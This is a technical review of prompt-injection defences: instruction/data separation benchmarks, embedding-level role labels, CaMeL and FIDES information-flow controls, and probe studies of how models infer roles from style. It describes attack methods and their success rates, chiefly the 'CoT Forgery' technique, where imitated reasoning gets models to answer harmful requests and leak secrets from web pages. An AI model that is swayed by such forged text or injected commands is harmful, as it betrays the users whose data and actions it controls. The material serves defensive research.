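Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, devised the measure that much of this work uses. They treat a model $g$ as a function of two inputs, an instruction $s$ and some data $d$. They then add a short request $x$, called a probe, to one input or the other, and define separation as the average difference between the two results:

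$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between two distributions of possible answers. If a model merely joins its two inputs, the probe can have the same effect in either place, making the separation zero.

Nobody can compare every possible answer, so the team built SEP, a dataset of 9,160 examples, each with a "witness" word that helps show whether a model has answered a probe. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. The probes are harmless, so a model can't do well just by refusing dangerous requests.

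Let $y^I$ be the answer when the probe is in the instruction, $y^D$ the answer when it is in the data, and $w$ the witness word. Over $n$ examples, the scores are

$$\widehat{\text{sep}} = \frac{\#\{w \in y^I \text{ and } w \notin y^D\}}{\#\{w \in y^I\}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{utility}} = \frac{\#\{w \in y^I\}}{n}$$

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 probes when they are in the instruction, and answers 180 of those 600 when they are in the data. Its utility is 60% and its separation is 420/600, or 70%.

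Nine models from 2023 and 2024 had separation scores between 13% and 73% when the system message contained the instruction and the user message contained the data. This was a harsh test, because developers train chat models to follow users. A prompt that spelled out which part was data raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, though GPT-4 had also helped to write the dataset. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5% but lowered their average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%.

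Separation needs to be read alongside utility, because it counts only the probes that a model answers when it should. After fine-tuning, Llama-2 7B had a separation score of 93.3% but a utility of only 16.5%. *SecOPD* (2026) points out that matching words can also make an attack look successful when the model has quoted an injected instruction without following it.

### Gains and losses

Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE on six pretrained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on about 52,000 ordinary instructions that included no attacks. The comparison models had special tokens around each block and a prompt identifying which part was data. The table gives SEP scores in percent for four of the six models.

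| Model | Separation: boundary tokens | Separation: ISE | Separation: ASIDE | Utility: boundary tokens | Utility: ISE | Utility: ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 36.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 57.3 | 66.3 |

ASIDE reduced utility more on the other two models. On Mistral 7B, it raised separation by 44 points, but utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. The team attributes the drop to a brittle utility measure, since a separate test of answer quality showed a slight gain. On Llama 3.1 8B, utility fell from 70.3% to 63.0%, and answer quality also slipped.

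ASIDE also cut the average success rate of injections hidden in emails, web pages and other text from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a set of attacks based on StruQ's, the average fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but the results varied widely by model. The success rate dropped from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1.

The rotated embeddings caused at least some of the resistance. When the team switched the probe tokens in the data to their unrotated embeddings in a trained ASIDE model, the model followed the probe almost twice as often, even though the words were the same.

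The evidence for ISE is more mixed. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on ordinary examples and reported that it resisted 66.4% of StruQ-style attacks with ISE, against 50.6% with boundary tokens alone. Zverev and colleagues ran the same attacks on the same base model and found almost no difference, 55.8% against 54.7%. The two studies' training data and prompts weren't identical, so the benefit may depend on such details. When Wu and colleagues included attacks in training, boundary tokens alone stopped 99.2% of attacks like those in the training data. ISE still helped when they also put injections at the start of the data, raising resistance from 82.9% to 90.3%.

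Kariyappa and Suh trained all their models on attacks, so hand-written attacks almost never worked, whichever kind of label the model had. Differences between the kinds of label appeared under a gradient-based attack that tries to make the model print a predetermined phrase. The table shows the percentage of these attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Training | Boundary tokens | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
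| Llama-3.2-3B | supervised | 38 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | preference pairs | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | supervised | 88 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | preference pairs | 32 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | supervised | 77 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | preference pairs | 13 | 4 | 2.8 |

AIR did best every time, while ISE did worse than boundary tokens on the smallest model. Training on preference pairs (SecAlign's method) often mattered as much as the type of label, even though the preference-trained models faced 200 steps of the search and the others only 50. AIR had little effect on answer quality in most cases, but lowered it by 4.2% in the supervised Llama-3.1-8B. Kariyappa and Suh had to start Qwen's source vectors five times larger, because its internal vectors are bigger and source vectors of the usual size barely changed them.

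*Heads of Security* (2026) retrained ASIDE on models that reason before answering and found that this made them worse at calling tools, a serious drawback for agents. The paper's own method uses learned gates on attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, with separate channels for trusted text, untrusted text and the template. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a developer can switch the labels on or off for each request. That paper also warns against comparing ASIDE's raw scores with those of other defences, because ASIDE starts from models without chat training.

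*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) tested a model designed to take account of where its text came from. On three datasets unlike the model's training data, no attack succeeded, while 17% to 24% of attacks succeeded against an undefended model. But SecAlign, which uses ordinary boundary tokens, also stopped every attack on two of the datasets, and only 6.9% succeeded on the third. At least on these tests, most of the protection was available without the new design.

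### A label is not a rule

Pant and colleagues seem too generous in presenting ASIDE as an early example of the separation their theorem calls for. They exempt models in which a tag survives every layer and attention cannot modify it, but ASIDE applies its rotation once, at the input, and the data then goes through the same attention and layers as the instructions.

Zverev and colleagues tested how well the role signal persists through the model by training a simple classifier to identify a token's role from its vector at each layer. They used instructions for half of the data passages so that the classifier couldn't rely on wording alone. With ASIDE, the classifier was 100% accurate at the first layer and remained more accurate than with the other methods. With ISE, accuracy also started at 100% but fell in later layers to about the level of an ordinary model. This supports Kariyappa and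 Suh's suspicion that the signal from input labels can weaken in later layers.

Yet even a perfectly readable label doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. ASIDE models still followed more than a quarter of the StruQ-style injections. Pant and colleagues' theorem also relies on the fact that a finite training set can't guarantee the right response to every possible rewording of an attack. That limit applies to models with labelled tokens too, although it doesn't establish how often they will fail.

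A model sometimes has to act on text marked as data. If a user asks an agent to follow the installation steps in a manual, the agent needs to treat some of that text as instructions. The label shows where the steps came from, but the model still has to judge what the user has authorised. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style affects how models represent its role more than ordinary role tags do. A label on every token might do more to offset the effect of style, but their experiments didn't test one.

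The set of sources is also fixed during training. ASIDE has two, instruction and data, and leaves further levels to future work. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting data into tool results and web pages where an application needs it, but each new source requires its own vector and more training. A developer can't add a label for a new kind of sender after training and expect the model to know what it means.

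The model's own words are especially hard to classify. ISE gives them a separate source label, AIR gives them the lowest privilege, and the original ASIDE treated them as data. An agent has to act on plans it wrote earlier, so a label that makes it less likely to follow its own output could do harm. The main tests of all three methods used single exchanges, so they don't show how the labels would work over a long task.

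Only someone who controls the model can add these labels. A customer of a hosted model sends messages through the vendor's interface and has no access to the embeddings. Even OpenAI's published template for its open models produces only a sequence of token IDs, with no second list for their sources. Outside developers can still mark the text itself, as in Spotlighting, or keep the source labels in their own software and check them before any tool runs.

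## Enforcing source and type outside the model

A model can still act against a label that only it reads. Ordinary software can check each action before it runs and consistently refuse any that is not allowed, however persuasive the text that prompted it.

Training may never stop prompt injection as fully as developers stopped SQL injection, the database attack to which StruQ compares it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the Centre published in December 2025. Passing commands and values separately stops SQL injection because a database treats the two differently and never runs a value. Language models lack this distinction, which trained hierarchies and marked data try to add.

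David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, someone uses a program's authority to do what they aren't authorised to do themselves. Developers should assume this will sometimes happen and limit the damage with safeguards that don't rely on a model. The article recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An agent that has just read a stranger's email could then do only what its owner would let the stranger do.

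The difference matters most when attackers can keep trying. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Automated attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A rule against paying unapproved accounts gives the same answer on the hundredth attempt as on the first. (The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which sells security tools for agents.)

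### A planner that never reads the email

Once a model has read untrusted text, anything it writes may be influenced by that text, and software can't tell which parts are. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models, a design he called the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses which tools to run, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

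If the user wants a summary of an email, the quarantined model writes it and the harness stores it in a variable. The privileged model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool or show to the user. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) describes such variables as opaque, meaning that the user can read them but the privileged model can't, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches the model that could carry it out.

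This protects the choice of tools, but an attacker can still tamper with the values passed to them. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, addressed that gap in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a request to tell Bob about a meeting when his address is somewhere in a chat channel. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

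1. Read the messages in the channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program. The privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the channel, so a hostile message in the channel can't add a fourth step. But the message can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

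CaMeL therefore records each value's *provenance* (where it first came from) and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, its arguments and these records to a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call. A policy that permits messages only to addresses from trusted sources would stop the third step, even if the quarantined model had found the right address. The user would then have to approve the message.

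### Labels and the rule for combining them

CaMeL settles the plan in advance. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the planner choose one tool call at a time and uses labels to restrict what it can do next. Each label states whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U) and gives the set $R$ of people who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, it combines their labels:

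$$(t_1, R_1) \sqcup (t_2, R_2) = (t_1 \sqcup t_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

When two inputs are combined, the trust part of the resulting label is T (trusted) only if both inputs are trusted, and U (untrusted) otherwise. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both. A model's output receives the combined label of everything in the model's context, because nobody can tell which parts influenced the output.

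The policies then need only the labels. Under the two basic policies that Costa and colleagues give, an action with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted, and data may go only to people allowed to read it.

In a basic agent, these rules soon block most useful work, because a single web page makes the whole context untrusted and the agent then can't use consequential tools for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by hiding only the parts of a tool result that would lower the context's label. The planner can pass a hidden part to a tool, have a quarantined model answer questions about it, or open it, which lowers the context's label.

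### What a narrow type can carry

The planner often needs to know something about the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model report to the planner, but only in integers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list. FIDES has a similar option that adds the data type to the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes/no answer where it would reject untrusted text.

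Suppose the attacker fully controls the quarantined model. If the answer must be one of $n$ options, the attacker can send only $n$ different messages, which carry at most $\log_2 n$ bits. For eight options, that is

$$\log_2 8 = 3 \text{ bits,}$$

the same as the answers to three yes/no questions. Now take a free-text field of 60 characters, each from a set of 64. It has $64^{60} = 2^{360}$ possible values and so carries up to 360 bits. An order to forward the user's mail to an outside address fits easily. With the eight options, the attacker can pick one but can't write a ninth, because the developer wrote them all.

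Some of the permitted types can carry more information than they appear to. An integer of unlimited size can encode any text as digits, so Jacob and colleagues' argument that an integer can't contain an instruction relies on the privileged model not decoding those digits. A limited range is safer, such as the scores from 0 to 10 in their shopping agent, which carry about 3.5 bits each.

Several narrow answers can also together carry a lot of information. A list of 100 eight-way choices carries up to 300 bits, as much as 50 characters of the text above. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for this reason. The type in a FIDES label doesn't track the total. Two yes/no answers together carry two bits, but their combined label is still "yes/no".

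### Booking a meeting, value by value

Suppose a user writes, "If Priya's latest email asks for a meeting, send her an invitation." The steps below follow an example from Costa and colleagues, with a fixed list of time slots like the one in Jacob and colleagues' calendar agent.

1. The planner calls the email tool. The harness labels the body untrusted and puts it in a variable.
2. The planner has the quarantined model say whether the email asks for a meeting, yes or no, and opens the answer.
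3. It has the quarantined model choose the proposed time from eight slots, and opens that answer too.
4. It requests a short description of the meeting and leaves the result in its variable.
5. It calls the calendar tool with the guest, the time and the name of the variable that holds the description.

| Value | Data type | Trust | Who may read it | Visible to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | text | trusted | anyone | yes |
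| Body of the email | text | untrusted | user, Priya | no |
| Meeting requested: "yes" | yes/no | untrusted | user, Priya | yes |
| Time: "Friday 15:00" | one of eight slots | untrusted | user, Priya | yes |
| Description: "Budget review, room 4" | text | untrusted | user, Priya | no |
| Guest: "Priya" | text | untrusted, but only through the two narrow answers | user, Priya | yes |
| Calendar's confirmation | text | untrusted | user | no |

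The guest's name comes from the user's request. But the planner writes it into the call after opening two answers drawn from the email, so the name takes on the label of the whole context. The confirmation also draws on the user's private calendar, so its permitted readers are {user, Priya} ∩ {user}, which is only the user.

In this example, the tool's policy lets untrusted data affect the decision, guest and time only through yes/no answers or eight-way choices. Here that influence is at most 1 + 3 = 4 bits. The description can be untrusted text if everyone who receives the invitation is allowed to read it. Priya is allowed to, so the software sends the invitation.

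If the email also contains a hidden instruction to send out the user's diary for the week, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tools and has never received the diary. At worst, it can choose the wrong slot or write a false description. If the planner had also given it the diary, perhaps to find a time that suited both people, the software would have treated the description as readable only by the user and blocked the invitation to Priya.

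### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Most tests of these designs use the AgentDojo benchmark, which *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the setup, in which an agent operates simulated versions of office software, a bank, a travel-booking service or Slack. The benchmark places injections where outside text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. After each run, code checks the simulated environment to see whether money has moved or a message has been sent, so no model has to judge the result.

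Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. They also report that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

Costa and colleagues tested labels with and without enforcement. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, a plain agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 injections. FIDES without policy checks carried out 21. This version hid untrusted text but let the planner open it and act on it. With the checks on, neither agent carried out any injections.

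The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel. The travel policies already allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context, so hidden variables only made the tasks harder. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES did better in travel (68%), and its average was 16% above that of the plain agent with checks.

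The result of zero successful attacks needs careful interpretation because of how the data was labelled. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own, marking a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. These labels allow a clean test of enforcement, but a real developer has no list of the places where attackers will write.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents whose planners need information from untrusted text. They measured how often each agent completed its task when it was not under attack and how often attacks succeeded.

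| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Software bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Most of these results come from tests with fixed attacks, which also made trained defences look strong before Nasr and colleagues broke them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a language model keeps rewriting an injection according to how often it succeeds. Five defences had nearly stopped the fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but the rewritten attacks got through four of them. The failure rate of one of the four, a filter called PIGuard, rose from zero to 28.0%.

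The exception was Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. A language model writes those rules, so Narisetty and colleagues aimed an adaptive attack at that model. On a small open model, Progent had cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers caution that their attack may have been weak. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer tasks under attack (27.1%, down from 45.2%) and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

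### When the next step depends on the text

AgentDojo may overstate how well designs that plan ahead perform. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it goes. Costa and colleagues instead counted any task in which the right tool calls or answer depend on the data, and found that these make up more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

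Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the shopper to log in first. Agents protected by CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent. Progent also performed poorly, because it is hard to write accurate rules for a larger set of tools. *Twin Agent* (2026) raises the same concern about software engineering, where an agent has to read test results and revise its approach many times.

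Bug fixing also shows how much can depend on free text. Jacob and colleagues' quarantined agent reads the bug report and passes on a category, an estimate of the size of the fix, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planner, which can also inspect a clean copy of the code, uses these to write three possible plans in ordinary prose. A judge that has read the report then returns the number of the best plan. The attacker can influence which plan is chosen, which amounts to about 1.6 bits of information, but can't write any of its text. This method gets some of the report's meaning across, but the agent still fixed only 45% of the bugs. Real reports often explain the problem in ways that a list of categories can't capture.

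Microsoft researchers Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reply in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is unfair, because an undefended agent gets credit for every task it finishes, although products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before most actions that change anything. They therefore count the tasks that an agent completes without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, a plain agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks this way. Labels alone raised this to 35.5%, FIDES to 50.1% and their new agent, Prudentia, to 59.1%.

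Prudentia uses FIDES's enforcement but shows the planner the labels and policies, so that the planner can look for actions they allow. The planner must also justify opening a variable before opening it. If it needs the content, it can ask the user to *endorse* the data, which changes the label to trusted. An emailed to-do list with ten items takes one endorsement instead of ten approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many interventions as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole benchmark) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

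These figures are based on the assumption that users approve the right things. An endorsement covers everything in the email, so a user who misses one hostile line among the ten makes that line trusted. Users may read each request more carefully when there are fewer of them, but Kolluri and colleagues didn't test this and leave the design of the prompts to future work.

Nikolaou and colleagues address a different problem with advance planning. CaMeL checks its policies as the program runs, so a long task can fail at its last step. CaMeLoT turns the program into a map of its possible paths and checks them all before any tool runs. In one example, a security team requires approval before anyone cuts a computer off from the network. If the plan has no approval step, the checker returns a path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model repairs the plan. To keep the map finite, the checker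 assumes each loop can repeat any number of times, which can block some safe plans. The method avoids wasted work, but it doesn't help with tasks that can't be planned until the agent has read something.

Vague requests cause trouble for every design. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the text said. Software can check a payment against a request to pay a particular bill, but a request to "deal with this email" gives it nothing to check against.

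### Wrong values and wrong labels

A false answer can have the right type. In the meeting example, Priya's email can get any of the eight slots into the calendar, including one she doesn't intend to keep. Jacob and colleagues accept that their method doesn't prevent deception and treat it as a separate problem from prompt injection. The shopping agent uses the median score over all reviews, so one dishonest review has little effect, though a seller with many fake reviews could still shift the median. A developer can also choose the options so that even the worst one does little harm, which is easier for meeting times than for payments.

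These checks barely constrain text that goes straight to a person. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The planner sends the summary on as instructed, and no policy blocks it. Requiring trusted arguments would prevent this, but would also rule out summaries of outside email. CaMeL's designers say explicitly that they do not try to prevent such attacks.

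Labelled data can also leak through an agent's behaviour. If an agent sends a message only when a secret document contains a certain word, anyone who sees the message learns something about the document, even though no text was copied from it. FIDES deliberately tracks only the direct movement of data, because blocking these indirect leaks would also block too many ordinary tool calls. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of which uses errors that an attacker triggers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) partly blames the choice of Python, whose error handling and flexible types make it hard to prove where information can flow.

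All of these systems also rely on the software to assign the right label at the start. They usually treat whatever the user types as trusted, so a stranger's message that the user pastes in gets the user's authority. Narisetty and colleagues add that in FIDES's deployed form, data that developers forget to label counts as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds mistakes especially likely where data passes between the tracked system and software that keeps no labels. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, though it would block more legitimate work until developers had labelled every source.

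## Whether models go by the label or by how text sounds

When an agent obeys a command hidden in a web page, the model may have processed the command as though the user had written it, or it may have registered that the text came from a tool and followed it anyway. The output alone doesn't show which happened. Clearer source labels would help with the first failure, while the second needs better training in which sources to obey.

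Experiments that move text between roles, like those of Wang and colleagues, can't show whether a model goes by the label or by how the text sounds, because its answers look the same either way. Ye and colleagues therefore looked inside the models. They concluded that models identify the speaker mostly from cues that anyone can imitate, above all writing style, and give the real tags little weight.

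### How a role probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the vectors that represent each token at each layer, to find out what information they contain. A probe trained to identify roles in ordinary conversations could do well by detecting style alone, because each role tends to have its own style. User messages tend to be questions and requests, while a model's reasoning reads like working notes.

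Ye and colleagues avoided this by using text with no natural role. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text and made five copies of each, tagged respectively as system text, user text, the model's reasoning, the assistant's reply and a tool result. Because the copies had the same words and the team left out the activations of the tags themselves, the probe could tell the copies apart only by how the tags changed the activations of those words. In some templates the reply comes after the reasoning, which would have made position a clue, so they added random filler to even out the positions.

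For a token with activations $h$, the probe gives role $r$ the probability

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'})}$$

Training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ for each role, and the probabilities for all the roles add up to 1. The paper calls the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the probability of the user role "Userness".

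The team kept a probe only if it could identify the tags around neutral text it hadn't seen before. The probe also had to identify the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, although it had never trained on a conversation.

### One conversation under three sets of tags

In the first test, the researchers ran a short conversation about growing tomatoes through gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. They ran it with the correct role tags, with no role tags, and with the whole conversation inside user tags. The table shows how strongly each kind of text scored for its original role.

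| Text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The user's messages | user | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The assistant's replies | assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With correct tags, the user's and assistant's words had reasoning scores of 3% and 5%, so the probe separated the roles well. Removing the tags hardly changed the results. The last version labelled all the text as the user's, but the reasoning passages still had a user score of only 2%.

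A probe trained only on the effect of tags also responds to untagged text. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning-like style moves the activations in the same direction as a reasoning tag, but further. Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two roles, user and reasoning, and that the reasoning score is $\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A reasoning tag adds 1 to $z$, a user tag subtracts 1, and reasoning-like style adds 4. Neutral text then scores 73% in reasoning tags and 27% in user tags, a large enough difference for the probe to learn. Text that sounds like reasoning scores 99% in reasoning tags, 98% with no tag and 95% in user tags.

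The team then repeated the test on four models, using 200 real conversations for which each model wrote new replies. This time they put everything in tool tags, to mimic an injected command in a web page. The table gives the scores for the users' own messages.

| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
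| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user score stayed between 76% and 88% inside tool tags. It should have fallen almost to zero if the tag decided the role. Tool tags had even less effect on replies in the assistant's style, which had assistant scores of 85% to 98%.

For system messages, position seems to matter more than style. In shuffled conversations without tags, text at the very start had a system score of nearly 100%, and the score fell steadily for later text. A correctly tagged system message inserted at token 100 scored about 5%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models give special status to the first few tokens, but Ye and colleagues tested this effect of position only on gpt-oss-20b.

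### What the probes can miss

Tags do leave a trace in the model's activations, since otherwise the probes could not have been trained on neutral text. The paper therefore overstates its results when it concludes that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal space.

Large changes in odds can also look small when percentages are close to 100. For gpt-oss-20b, the fall from 99.7% to 87.6% means the odds in favour of the user role dropped from about 330:1 to about 7:1, though this conversion is rough because the scores are averages over many tokens. For gpt-oss-120b, the odds barely moved. Tags therefore have some influence, which varies by model, but style outweighs them.

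A linear probe also detects only the directions it learned from its training text, and a model might represent the source of a passage in some other way. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) looked for such a signal by training probes to tell instructions from data, with and without quotation marks. In its strictest test, the formatting paired with instructions in training was paired with data in testing, so a probe that relied on formatting should have failed. The probes still reached an AUROC of about 0.92. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) This suggests that models represent more than surface form, although telling instructions from data is different from reading the message tag.

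The four models in the replication have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. The method also suits some models better than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that a linear probe easily separated user and assistant text in every model they tried, but that reasoning was often harder to separate. gpt-oss-20b, the model they studied most closely, separates all the roles unusually well.

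### Forged reasoning

A model normally relies on conclusions it has already reached, because reasoning would be of little use if it had to start again each time. If it identifies its own reasoning by style, it should also rely on conclusions that an outsider writes in that style. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack they call CoT Forgery. A second model wrote a short passage that imitated the target's reasoning and concluded that a harmful request was acceptable. The researchers added the passage to the request and sent both as one user message, without retrying or adjusting it.

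They tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test of resistance to jailbreaks. Plain requests and ordinary jailbreaks succeeded 0% to 4% of the time. With forged reasoning, the success rate averaged about 60%. It was above 80% for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models. The attack also succeeded 74% to 92% of the time on models from three Chinese companies.

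To test whether the forged passages worked simply because they were persuasive, the researchers replaced the justifications with absurd ones, based on facts such as what the user was wearing. The absurd justifications worked 60% of the time, and the plausible ones 63%. The gap should have been much larger if the models had treated the passages as a stranger's arguments.

Ye and colleagues also had a model reword each forgery in ordinary language, keeping the argument but removing phrasing typical of the target's reasoning. The forgeries' success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing just one two-word phrase common in the models' reasoning lowered it by 19%.

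The same approach worked on agents. When a web page contained only a fake user command to send out a file of secrets, most of the models almost never obeyed, though gpt-oss-20b obeyed 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning to the page raised the attack's success rate to between 56% and 70%.

The probes gave matching results on gpt-oss-20b. The forged passages in the user messages averaged a reasoning score of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Ye and colleagues suggest that the forgeries contain phrases typical of reasoning more densely. Rewording the forgeries lowered their reasoning score to 29% and raised their user score to 63%, so the probe mostly assigned the text to its true source.

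### Predicting which attacks succeed

Probe scores are available before a model writes its first word, so the researchers checked whether the scores predicted which attempts would succeed. They pooled the 313 forgeries with the 313 reworded versions and sorted all 626 attempts by reasoning score. The success rate was 9% in the group with the lowest scores and 90% in the group with the highest.

That pool mixes two very different kinds of text, though, and rewording can change more than the apparent speaker. A second experiment came closer to isolating the role. The researchers gave an agent based on gpt-oss-20b a web page to summarise and hid a command in the page. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it, using 212 templates. Some templates stated in plain words that the command came from the user or from a tool, others imitated the headers of different models' chat templates,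 and a control group had no role information.

The team measured the user score of the command's tokens, excluding the template. In 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of all templates but 100% of the top 5% by user score. An unsupported claim about who is speaking therefore moved the activations in the same direction as a genuine user tag.

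Those templates might have been better attacks for reasons unrelated to the score, so the researchers ran a regression that controlled for the role each template declared. Among templates with the same declared role, a rise of 0.1 in the user score (on a scale from 0 to 1) went with odds of success about 1.8 times as high.

If the score predicts attacks, software could flag text whose apparent role differs from its real tag. So far the score looks like a useful signal but a weak detector. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) rebuilt the probes for newer Qwen and Gemma models and measured how much untrusted passages resembled system text. Using this measure to detect injections gave AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82.

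### From prediction to cause

Owain Mogford, a security tester, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. But he questioned whether they show that the role score causes the model to comply. Style might change the score and separately make the model comply. The score would then predict compliance, but changing it alone would not affect compliance.

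The direct test is to change the activations without changing the text. Mogford first tried *steering*, adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. He used 16 harmful requests, each with a forgery and a reworded version of that forgery. Steering could raise a reworded forgery's reasoning score to about 0.93, but the reworded forgeries still succeeded only 25% of the time, compared with 75% for forgeries in the original style at the same score.

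The score's apparent lack of effect means little, because the set-up was too weak to detect a cause. He ran a control with a vector built from the difference between successful and refused attacks. That vector should have changed the outcome if anything could, but it barely did.

Mogford then replaced the activations of a forged passage with those of its reworded version, and success dropped from 75% to 25%. But a random change of the same size reduced success just as much, so the drop couldn't be attributed to the role. He left the question open, but made two observations that count somewhat against the paper's account. About 95% of the difference between the activations of forged and reworded text lay outside the directions the probe measures, and the score no longer predicted success when he compared only texts in the same style.

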